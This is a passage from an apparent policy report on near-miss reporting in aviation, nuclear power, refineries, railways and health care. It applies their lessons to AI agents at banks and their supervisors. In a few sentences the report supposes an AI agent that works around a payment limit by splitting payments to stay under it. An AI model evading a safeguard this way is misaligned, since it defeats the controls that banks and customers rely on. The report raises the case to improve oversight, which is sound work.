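Most of the 4,700 were probably not near misses. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of planes by sight, and radar data does not show when they were doing so. The 500-foot row is a fairer comparison with pilot reports, because the FAA's definition of a near midair collision uses the same distance. The periods and definitions do not match exactly, but on that measure radar found nearly four times as many events as pilots reported through ASAP, a ratio that could not be calculated from the reports alone.

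The reports were much more useful for understanding how a collision might happen. They described garbled radio messages, one controller handling both planes and helicopters, helicopters flying too high, and confusion on the approach to the runway where the PSA jet was about to land. The investigation covered all of these problems. In April 2024, a pilot whose plane had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter told ASRS that the airport needed "better separation".

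### Why nobody acted on them

An FAA computer system designed to pick out risky encounters from radar data flagged 874 around Reagan National Airport (DCA) between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots can follow every rule and still come dangerously close to each other, particularly if the rules allow them to judge distances by eye at night.

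Some controllers at the airport's tower did recognize the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that stretch of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

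However, the warnings were a tiny share of the reports the analysts received. Only 85 of the 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport concerned close calls with helicopters, as did 90 of 172,518 mandatory reports from controllers. A comparison with other airports would also have been reassuring, since planes near Reagan National received 13.9 climb or descend alerts per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't issue these alerts below 900 feet, so the figures missed some of the worst encounters. The NTSB still concluded that the FAA had several opportunities to identify the risk. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) adds that staff in the FAA's air traffic arm feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

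The evidence was also scattered. PSA could not see the radar data on close encounters. The Army took no part in the national data-sharing programme, and its own near-miss system contained nothing about the area. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered alerts in other aircraft, and one changed its procedures once it found out. In 1974 a single airline had the whole warning and did not share it, but by 2025 several organisations each had part of the evidence and nobody was responsible for combining it.

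The NTSB recommended that the FAA write an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved in an event. These recommendations would mostly help the FAA use existing data better. A financial supervisor planning to collect reports of AI near misses would need to settle the same matters, including who must respond when the reports show a pattern.

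### What does not carry over to a bank

ASRS works by offering individuals an incentive to report. A pilot often knows about a mistake before anyone else does, holds a licence that the FAA can suspend, and may be on board the next time something goes wrong. An AI failure at a bank usually shows up first in the bank's own systems. When the payment limit stops 12,000 duplicate refunds, the payment system logs the rejection whether or not anyone reports it. Most of the staff who see the log don't hold a licence that a supervisor could take away.

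The firm then decides whether to report, and it worries about fines, lawsuits and closer supervision. Waiving a penalty for one employee would do little to ease those worries, and a safe harbour for the bank itself raises different legal problems.

Flight-data monitoring is a closer match than ASRS, since a bank could automatically record every batch that a safeguard stops. But the FAA can check what pilots and airlines tell it against its own radar, while a financial supervisor has no independent view of a bank's payment system and would depend on the bank's definitions and logs. Those logs may also omit important details, much as half the planes at Reagan National did not record traffic warnings. If the payment system records only "limit exceeded" and not which system prepared the batch, nobody searching the records later will know that an AI agent was involved. The agent's supplier may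 also be unaware of the close call, as the helicopter operators were, unless somebody is required to tell it.

Some AI near misses at a bank still come to light only if a person reports them. When a reviewer almost approves the refusal of a valid claim, for example, only the reviewer and the colleague who asked about it know how close it was. The reviewer has more to fear from the employer than from the regulator, so a promise like ASAP's, which covers discipline at work, would suit them better than the FAA's promise to pilots who report to NASA.

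## How do the nuclear and chemical industries choose which harmless events to report?

Operators of US nuclear plants must tell the regulator when important safeguards fail and when an emergency system has to activate, even if it works correctly and nobody is hurt. These rules leave less to individual judgement than at a bank, where a reviewer who almost approves the wrong letter has to decide whether the mistake is worth reporting. Oil refineries and chemical plants count events similar to the nuclear ones but keep most of the results private.

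### What a US nuclear plant must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, receives two kinds of report from operators. Operators send quick notifications under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and written reports under *Licensee event report system*. Both rules are in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The written reports cover many of the events in the quick notifications, and some others.

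| Deadline | Examples of what triggers a report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The protection system shuts down a running reactor, or the operator starts a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require |
| 8 hours | The operator finds a serious weakness in a main safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped the plant from removing heat or containing radioactive material |
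| 60 days, in writing | Most of the events above, and any operation outside the plant's operating limits, with a few exceptions |

An automatic reactor shutdown is the closest match to the blocked refunds. The protection system detects a problem and stops the reactor, much as the payment limit stopped the batch. The operator must report the shutdown within four hours, even if the system worked as designed, unless the shutdown was part of a planned sequence.

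The rules filter out some minor faults. Reactors have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains. If one pump fails but another in the same system could have done its job, the plant has not lost the safety function, so the failure alone does not require a report on that ground. But the operator must report a single cause that disables two trains of one safety system, or trains in several systems. A comparable event at a bank would be a software release that breaks both the refund agent and the payment limit.

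The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes several harmless events that led to written reports. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant mistakenly closed a valve, which disabled one train of a system that removes leftover heat from the reactor while the other train was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the plant filed its report after 59 days. At Dresden, a routine test found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. Staff vented it in 38 minutes, and the plant later withdrew its report because a contractor concluded the system would have worked anyway.

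A written report must explain how staff discovered each failure and give its cause, if known. It must also identify the manufacturer and model of every failed component, and any other equipment that could have done the same job. The information about other equipment matters most for judging how close an event came to an accident.

The NRC has also tried to reduce the number of reports. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reporting of events with little or no safety significance. More recently, the NRC proposed dropping some quick notifications of non-emergency events, although the rule still required them in July 2026. The NRC (2021) reported that commenters broadly agreed their organisations could manage without these notifications, and that several from industry named the written reports as a primary source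 of operating experience. The slower written reports therefore seem more valuable for learning than the quick notifications.

### How the NRC measures a near miss

A precursor is an event that removes one or more safeguards against a serious accident, which for the NRC means damage to the reactor's core. In 1978 a review committee recommended studying precursors, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all US reactors together rather than grade individual plants.

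NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

1. A contractor compares each written report with a list of warning signs, such as a lost power supply or a failed safety system. About 85% of reports show none of them and go no further.
2. An analyst examines the rest and drops those that simple worst-case assumptions show to be minor.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst uses a computer model of that particular plant. The model maps how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to core damage.
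4. The analyst enters the event as it happened. Equipment that failed stays failed, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing.
5. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a power cut, the model gives the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was merely out of order, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.
6. The analyst compares the result with the cut-offs. A probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) normally makes the event a precursor, and at least one in a thousand (10⁻³) makes it a significant precursor.

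The operator has 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before the NRC publishes it.

Under this method, a quiet fault can rank above a dramatic one. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana triggered an automatic shutdown. The NRC put the probability of core damage at six in a million. The cut-off for disturbances varies by plant, and Waterford's was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A faulty emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant did count as a precursor for both reactors, because it had not been in working order for 96 days.

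Operators filed 165 written reports in 2024. Analysts studied 24 of the reported events and classed nine as precursors. They added a tenth, a generator failure that an inspection found and the operator had not reported, which shows that independent checks are useful even when the reporting rule is detailed.

The number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk. The NRC found 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. But a threshold that admitted only the most serious events would leave very little to study. The NRC uses the label "abnormal occurrence" only for events it considers significant for public health or safety, and no event at a commercial nuclear plant qualified in fiscal year 2025.

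### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still contained the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches, but the lining held, so there was no accident.

Two more faults emerged at Davis-Besse later that year. After a major leak, a reactor's pumps must draw the spilled water from a sump and send it back through the core. Debris could have clogged the sump, and any that got through would probably have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

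NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) examined the three faults together over one year. The most likely path to core damage had three steps:

- The weakened lid causes a large leak: probability 0.03 in that year, compared with 0.000005 normally.
- Debris clogs the sump: probability 0.2.
- Operators fail to restore the flow of water: probability 0.8.

Multiplying these gives about 0.005. The NRC then added the other paths and subtracted the plant's normal risk to get 0.006, or about one in 170. That is six times the cut-off for a significant precursor.

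Scoring the three reports separately would have missed most of the risk, because the faults were far more dangerous in combination. The NRC's estimate for the damaged lid alone was 0.0006, and its estimates for the sump and the pumps were a few in a million or less. The combined figure is ten times the figure for the lid, because the lid made a leak likely while the other faults weakened the plant's response to one. Some of the difference arises because the combined analysis also used more pessimistic assumptions about sumps in general.

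The NRC now routinely looks for overlapping faults, but it can miss some because analysts search back through no more than a year of a plant's reports and operators don't usually have to report the failure of a single train.

The figure of 0.006 is uncertain, partly because the NRC relied on experts' judgement about how fast the cavity had grown. Different assumptions about the leak and the sump gave results from roughly 0.002 to 0.03, all above the cut-off, so the classification is more reliable than the number. The final analysis came out almost three years after the discovery, too late to guide the response but still useful for learning.

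A duty to report lost safeguards works only if people inspect those safeguards. No reporting rule could have revealed the cavity before somebody found it, and the plant's owner concluded that the nozzle above it had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

### An earlier warning from the same plant

Davis-Besse had produced a different warning 25 years earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The water level in one part of the system rose even as the pressure fell, and operators who relied on the level interfered with the emergency cooling when they shouldn't have. Somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

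On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there also trusted the rising water level and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, and the NRC each investigated the 1977 event. Neither told other operators what to do in a similar event at their plants, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written in an internal memo that fuel damage was "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the same thing happened at full power. The commission blamed poor communication within and between the companies, and found a similar problem at the NRC.

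United Airlines had also not shared its warning with others in 1974, but in the nuclear case the regulator knew about the event too, so a stricter duty to report would have changed little. Nobody was responsible for turning the report into instructions for other plants.

Scoring the event might not have been enough either. The NRC later put the 1977 event's chance of leading to core damage at one in a thousand, just high enough to count as a significant precursor. Of the 14 other significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, 11 scored higher. The score measures how close one plant came to core damage, but the more important lesson in 1977 was how many other crews would make the same mistake. A supervisor that ranked AI near misses only by potential loss could similarly overlook an agent that splits small payments to get under a limit.

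### The industry's own watchdog

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to set standards and share operating experience. INPO collects reports from every US nuclear plant, including some on faults too minor to concern the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It picks out the ones with lessons for other plants and sends its members recommendations. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and check whether managers have acted on the recommendations.

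INPO does not publish its evaluations, but it still has considerable influence. Utility executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The utilities also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate after Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

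Banks have a weaker version of that incentive. A bank whose AI agent sends bad payments may lose customers to its rivals, although the rivals would have more reason to worry if they used the same supplier.

INPO had existed for 22 years when staff found the cavity at Davis-Besse. A task force concluded that the near miss was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of its findings. Despite better sharing, the NRC, the plant's owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience properly.

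### Four tiers at refineries and chemical plants

The best-known reporting scheme for refineries and chemical plants grew out of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Operators overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower had shown abnormally high liquid levels or pressures in most startups over the previous five years. BP had not investigated those startups as near misses.

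In 2007 the board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard set of safety indicators. The union withdrew, and API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It is voluntary and has four tiers. The third column shows roughly where versions of the refund fault would fall.

| Tier | What a site counts | In the refund example | Who sees the figures |
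|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a high threshold quantity | £1.8 million goes out | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a lower threshold quantity | 20 duplicate refunds go out | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that has to open | The payment limit stops the batch | The company |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | Staff skip a scheduled test of the limit | The company |

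A release can count as a Tier 1 event because of its size, even if it causes no harm. For flammable gas released outdoors, the threshold is 500 kg within an hour, compared with 50 kg for Tier 2. A 600 kg leak in that time is therefore a Tier 1 event even if the gas disperses harmlessly. The amount released is a rough measure of what could have happened, and a site can estimate it without calculating accident probabilities.

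Companies have a reasonable case for keeping Tier 3 and 4 data internal. Each site chooses indicators that suit its own equipment, so a refinery with more alarms may record more challenges without being more dangerous. If companies had to publish the totals, managers would also have a reason to define fewer events as challenges.

However, outsiders then can't combine near misses from different companies. If ten banks followed this model and blocked the same faulty batch of refunds, each would record a Tier 3 event and the supervisor would hear about none of them.

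Oil and gas producers share some near misses as written accounts instead of totals. *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the international producers' association IOGP, contains companies' descriptions of fatal incidents and "high potential" events. These accounts can show how a safeguard failed even when the companies' figures are not comparable.

### What carries over to an AI agent at a bank

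The NRC can calculate the probability of core damage because engineers have mapped the main ways a reactor can fail and have decades of data on pumps and valves. There is usually no such map for an AI agent at a bank, and its supplier may replace the underlying model within months, which makes old failure rates doubtful. There is also no single equivalent of core damage, since the agent might pay the wrong people, leak customers' data or treat some customers unfairly. Unlike a pump or valve, an agent might also work around a safeguard, for example by splitting payments to avoid a limit.

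Even reactor models can be badly wrong. The NRC's standard model had put the probability of sump failure at 0.00005, but the precursor analysis for Davis-Besse used 0.2 for a large leak, 4,000 times as high. Debris at the plant explains only part of the difference, because research had already suggested that the standard figure was too low for many reactors. Any probability calculated for an AI agent deserves even more caution.

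For a narrow task with few safeguards, though, a bank can build a small risk model of its own. With the earlier figures of eight bad batches a year and a limit that misses 2% of them, each bad batch has a 0.02 probability of causing a serious loss. If somebody sets the limit so high that it stops nothing for 30 days, the probability of a loss is the probability that at least one bad batch arrives in that time, which is 1 − e^(−8 × 30/365), or about 48%. With a working limit, the probability of a loss over the same 30 days would be about 1.3%.

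The badly set limit therefore adds about 47 percentage points of risk, even if no bad batch arrives. Under the NRC's approach, a month in which nothing went wrong would score more than 20 times as high as the afternoon when the agent produced 12,000 duplicate refunds. The 2% and the eight batches a year are invented, but the ranking would stay the same even if both were far off. A bank that recorded only the agent's failures would miss the badly set limit, which is the more serious problem.

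The description of the safeguards is the part of the method that carries over best. A bank does not need a full model of the agent to record which safeguards failed, for how long, what else was broken at the time and what could still have prevented a loss. A supervisor could base a reporting threshold on these records.

This is harder for an agent with a broad job, such as answering any question a customer asks, because the bank may not know which failures to guard against. Ortega's proposed list of safety claims for frontier models could partly make up for this, since an event that disproves a claim matters even if nobody foresaw how it would happen. Ortega would also let a government agency require every relevant AI provider to adopt the resulting fixes, even those that had not yet had the problem. Operators of similar reactors needed that kind of follow-up after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

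## Does near-miss reporting make anything safer?

The nuclear regulator and the reactor's designer both knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, but this didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Other industries have tried to measure whether near-miss reporting reduces accidents. The best evidence comes from US railways, where derailments fell at some sites that joined a reporting scheme. However, only one site improved while a comparable site outside the scheme did not. Health care has collected far more reports, but there is less evidence that they have improved safety.

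### Four American railways

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US rail safety, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a trial in 2007 and modelled it on NASA's reporting scheme for pilots. Railway employees send reports to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names. A team of workers, managers and government inspectors then looks for causes and recommends fixes. The railway agrees not to punish employees for certain mistakes they report.

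*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites, two at freight railways and two at passenger railways, for about five years each.

| Site | Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (down 41%) | A similar site on the same railway: up 9%, not statistically significant |
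| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 to 0.56 (down 30%) | No outside site; months of low and high use at Site 2 |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (down 20%), not statistically significant | None |
| 4 | Derailments due to human factors, per year | 3.8 to 2.2 (down 41%), not statistically significant | Parts of the same railway outside the scheme: down 39% |

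Site 1 has the strongest result, because its derailment rate is adjusted for traffic and the comparison site did not improve. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate and still had the higher rate at the end, so it had more room to improve. It also appears to have had a second safety programme, which could explain part of the fall in its rate.

Site 4 had the same 41% fall as Site 1, but derailments fell almost as much in the parts of the railway that had no reporting scheme, so the fall is weak evidence that the scheme worked. Nobody made that comparison for Sites 2 and 3.

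At Site 2, the evaluators counted a month as "high use" if employees reported at least one damaged switch. They adjusted for snowfall, which was heavier during the scheme and can cause derailments. Most of the low-use period came before the scheme began, so this is largely a before-and-after comparison. Injuries at Site 2 also fell by 18%, but under a different definition of high use. The evaluators chose each site's measures guided by interviews and the problems employees had reported. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it also makes finding one by chance more likely.

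Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. At an estimated $10,000 per hearing, this saved the railway about $890,000. The drop is weak evidence of improved safety, however, because a scheme that protects people from discipline should reduce hearings even if those people make as many mistakes as before.

### Why derailments may have fallen

A plausible explanation from Site 2 is that crews began reporting damaged switches, which has little to do with analysing data. A train can damage a switch by passing through it when it is set the wrong way. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves to avoid punishment, and if they did it badly, the next train could derail. Once the scheme protected them, they told a manager, who had the switch repaired properly.

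The review team also tried to prevent trains from damaging switches, but it was unsure whether its fixes worked because the damage kept happening. So at least part of the improvement probably came from telling the right person quickly. A bank has a similar problem if an employee sets a payment limit too high, notices a week later and quietly corrects it. Somebody needs to check whether bad payments went out during that week, and a report to a supervisor three months later would be too late.

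At Site 1, managers went from recording 0.3 incidents a month, mostly damaged switches, to recording 2.8. Over roughly the same period, the cost of incidents due to human factors, relative to traffic, fell by 53%, though the fall was not statistically significant and the evaluators excluded one month with a derailment that cost more than $2 million. Still, anyone who judged Site 1 by its incident count would have concluded that it was becoming much more dangerous.

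Site 4 produced more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as any other site, but it did not get better results. Some employees seemed to want protection from discipline more than to explain what had happened, so their reports contained too little detail. Trust was also poor. One employee was out of work for six months after the railway disciplined him for an offense related to his report.

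### What happened when the scheme grew

Both freight railways left after the pilot, including the one with the strong result at Site 1. Its managers worried that a national database would not keep the site and its employees anonymous. In August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railways took part, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. About 77% of eligible employees worked for railways outside the scheme.

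A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging than the first. It found lower accident rates at participating railways in some cases, but not consistently over time. The researchers could not separate the scheme's effect from that of other safety measures. Only one railway they studied formally tracked its fixes and their results.

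The fixes were often modest. Of the 232 that Multer and colleagues classified, about 20% were written communications and less than 16% were engineering changes. Review teams could often produce a sign or a notice themselves, but for anything expensive they had to ask senior managers, who might delay or refuse.

In March 2023, all the largest US freight railways committed to joining the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers only the first nine months of a trial at three terminals of one of these railways, and has no accident figures. Employees were wary of promises of confidentiality and protection, partly because the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year.

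Each terminal had its own review team, which knew the site well but rarely thought about the others. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other locations probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider fix. Ten banks using the same faulty refund agent could easily make the same mistake, even if each investigated its own near miss well.

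### Three million reports a year

The national reporting system of England's National Health Service (NHS) accepts events that "could have or did lead" to patient harm, so it covers near misses as well as injuries. Staff and others recorded 804,069 incidents in the first three months of 2026, a rate of about 3.2 million a year, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Among incidents with a recorded level of physical harm, 64% involved none and another 30% involved low harm.

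The previous system received about 2.3 million reports in 2021. NHS England thinks the growth in reports probably reflects a greater willingness to record incidents, and warns against reading it as a decline in safety. The same caution applies to comparisons between hospitals. General hospital organisations recorded from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 days of bed use, and those with the highest rates may simply be more open about incidents.

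Even counts of the most serious incidents can change for administrative reasons. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) shows that the average number of incidents recorded as fatal rose 128%, from 558 to 1,273 a month, after a new national reporting system replaced the old one. NHS England considers a real rise in harm unlikely and suggests several other explanations, including unfamiliar software and the loss of a step in which hospitals checked the harm level before uploading a report. A financial supervisor that redesigned its incident form could cause a similar jump and mistake it for a rise in AI failures.

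Reports also miss most of what goes wrong. Researchers can check this by searching patients' records for unreported incidents. Macrae (2015) writes in *The problem with incident reporting* that reporting systems detect only a tiny fraction of events that harm patients. The editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls hospitals' monthly counts "largely uninformative", except as a measure of staff's willingness to report.

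By the mid-2010s, health workers around the world had filed millions of reports, but there was little evidence that reporting made care safer. Reporting may still have had an effect that was hard to detect, because hospitals change many things at once, and a fall in harm may not show up in the reports if they miss most incidents.

### Too many reports, too few investigations

Macrae, a psychologist who has advised the NHS on patient safety, writes that "we collect too much and do too little." He blames the way health care copied aviation. Airlines had spent decades investigating serious events before they built large reporting systems, but hospitals adopted the forms and databases without an equivalent ability to investigate.

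Macrae's example is patient falls, which made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in the English system. Falls matter, but investigators learn very little from the thousandth report of an ordinary one. If staff diligently keep reporting the same problem, the organisation is failing to learn from their reports. Macrae would count common falls by other means and keep the reporting system for serious, unusual or surprising events.

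He would also ask for less detail in reports. The first account of an event is often wrong, so the report only needs to alert an investigator, who can establish the facts. He thinks the investigator should belong to an independent team that reports to the board, because line managers may filter bad news or use reports to punish staff.

Macrae argues from experience and earlier research. He did not compare two kinds of reporting system in a trial, so he does not show that aviation's approach would have saved patients. But his diagnosis fits the English figures, which can grow by hundreds of thousands a year without showing whether hospitals are safer. A lack of encouragement to report no longer seems to be the main obstacle either. In the NHS's 2025 staff survey, 86% of respondents said their organisation encouraged reporting, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026).

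Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* summarises a 2016 article arguing that local and national systems receive too many reports, and that reporting should concentrate on helping each hospital learn. Applied to banks, this would mean that each bank handles its own near misses and the supervisor has little reason to collect them. That seems right for a problem in one bank's own payment settings, but it works less well when the problem starts with a supplier that several banks share.

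### Why safer firms may report more

Even if banks with more near-miss reports had fewer serious losses, the reports might not be the reason. A well-run bank probably tests its software more carefully, monitors its agents more closely and treats staff who admit mistakes more fairly. All of these could prevent losses and increase reporting, even if nobody read the reports.

Failures can also affect reporting. A bank that has just had an expensive failure may tell everyone to report more, which would make reporting appear to cause failures. Comparing each bank with its own past removes some permanent differences between banks, but not the effects of other changes made at the same time as the change in reporting. For example, a new head of risk might introduce both a reporting scheme and better testing.

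The cleanest solution would be to choose randomly which banks join first. Even then, serious losses might be too rare to show an effect. Suppose each bank expects 0.16 serious losses a year, the earlier estimate for a payment limit that misses 2% of bad batches. If 15 out of 30 banks joined a scheme that cut those losses by 30%, the supervisor would need about 60 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level.

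The railway evaluators partly avoided this problem because small derailments are common. At Site 1, they included derailments too minor to require a report to the regulator. A bank scheme could likewise count smaller harms that banks record for other reasons, such as mistaken refunds they have to recover from customers.

The number of reported near misses would be a poor measure of success because the scheme itself changes how many people report. The railway evaluators had a similar problem with speeding, the most common subject of reports. They could have counted how often drivers lost their certification, but drivers who reported speeding to the scheme kept theirs, so the count would have fallen even if trains had gone just as fast. The evaluators therefore never found out whether the fixes for speeding worked.

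### What AI incident databases have changed

There is even less evidence that public databases of AI failures improve safety. The AI Incident Database held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports when Russo, Orlando and colleagues studied it for *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The reports come from journalism, academic work and institutional investigations, and editors link each one to an incident by hand.

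Most near misses, like the blocked refunds, never reach these sources. One entry describes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. If the robot had only knocked the can over, the incident would probably not have been recorded.

Russo and colleagues report that researchers and teachers use the database for studies of AI governance and regulation, classroom exercises, and assessments of ethical risks in health care, cybersecurity and hiring. These uses help people understand what can go wrong, but they do not show that a company changed a system because of an entry, or that any type of failure became less common afterwards.

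Russo and colleagues tested software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to. The software could save editors time and help them notice repeated failures sooner. But editors may still be unable to tell from two news stories about similar chatbots whether the chatbots failed for the same reason.

Sidhu and colleagues treat monitoring, reporting and analysis as separate stages. They explain that investigators need records for the analysis stage showing what the agent did, how its task or permissions changed, which safeguards were in place and who approved them. A journalist will rarely have any of these records. Sidhu and colleagues also note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers every entry, and uses a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The leaderboard may improve coverage, but it rewards the number of reports, which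 Macrae thinks hospitals overvalued.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is a better example of learning, since other developers found similar incidents afterward. A public database could help spread detailed accounts like this, but someone with access to the systems has to write them, and others have to search for the same problem.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that governments should set up a reporting system for AI because regulators lack the evidence to tell real harms from speculative ones. They warn that broad or vague duties could discourage participation or bury the system in poor reports, so they would start by requiring reports of severe events and keeping reports of lesser ones voluntary. Their case rests partly on the long use of similar systems in medicine and transport, but the English experience shows that a system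 can last for decades without anyone establishing that it prevents harm. Their more limited aim, giving regulators better information, is easier to achieve.

### What the better railway sites had in common

The three sites where Ranney and colleagues saw improvements each had a senior manager who supported the scheme and had influence across the railway. Workers at these sites helped carry out the fixes, and the two sides settled disputes over discipline without destroying trust. Site 4 did poorly on most of these points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four sites and the same team judged both how well each site ran the scheme and what it achieved.

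A common recommendation is to give feedback to the people who report, and employees said that without it they were unsure whether their reports mattered. But communication and data analysis were each only fair or poor at three or more of the four sites, so at least two of the three sites that improved had each weakness. Being able to get a fix made may therefore matter more than a polished newsletter or a sophisticated database.

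Ranney and colleagues found that having detailed reports was more useful than having many, which seems to contradict Macrae's advice to keep reports short. The two probably differ because Macrae's investigator can go back to the people involved. A C3RS review team receives a report without names, so it mostly has to work with what the reporter wrote and NASA added.

Metro-North, a passenger railway near New York, found a partial solution. When it already knows about an event, it can invite the employees involved to talk to the review team in confidence. It also has a full-time manager who analyses data for the team, since most team members have other jobs. Multer and colleagues present this as good practice, but they do not show how much of any safety improvement it caused.

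A short report about an AI agent could be enough if the bank has kept the agent's logs and an investigator can read them. A supervisor that received the same report without the bank's name would need more detail, because it could not ask the bank follow-up questions. Someone would also need the power to act on the findings. If the fault is in a supplier's model, the bank's review team can tighten the payment limit but cannot repair the model. The supervisor cannot repair it either, and may lack the authority to make the supplier do so.

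## What do banks and their supervisors already do with near-miss records?

Banks were recording near misses long before they had AI agents. Since the early 2000s, large banks have employed specialists in operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. These specialists keep databases of what has gone wrong, and many of the databases include events that caused no financial loss.

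Near-miss records usually stay inside the bank. International capital rules leave out events without a loss, and so does the main scheme banks use to share data. Malaysia's central bank requires near-miss reports, although not specifically for AI. Supervisors elsewhere have set up surveys and forums on AI, but these mostly collect information about how firms use it rather than about its failures.

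### Loss records and bank capital

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb unexpected losses. Some of it covers operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standards for banks, sets out what larger banks must record about each loss:

- the gross loss, before the bank recovers any money;
- the dates when the event began, when the bank discovered it and when the loss reached the accounts;
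- any money recovered, for instance from an insurer;
- the causes, in a level of detail that suits the size of the gross loss.

A bank that followed the last item would write almost nothing about the cause of a near miss, because the gross loss is zero, even though the cause is the part most worth knowing.

The records can affect how much capital a bank needs. The Committee sets a baseline, B, from figures in the bank's accounts and multiplies it by ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8), where L is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. The multiplier is 1 when L equals B. For a bank with a baseline of €270 million, that happens when losses average €18 million a year. If they averaged €36 million, the multiplier would rise to 1.24 and the bank would need about €335 million in capital.

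For the same bank, one extra loss of €2 million, roughly the size of variant B, would raise the requirement by about €0.9 million for ten years. A near miss of any size would add nothing, so the bank has a mild incentive to classify a borderline event as a near miss.

Countries can switch the multiplier off by setting it to 1. The EU has done so, but its larger banks must still keep ten years of loss data, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that share loss data, lists Australia as ignoring past losses and Canada as counting them.

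### How an AI failure can drop out of the data

The Basel calculation includes an event only if it costs the bank at least €20,000 (about £17,000). National supervisors may raise the minimum to €100,000 for larger banks. The blocked refunds took three hours of staff time, which would cost far less than either minimum.

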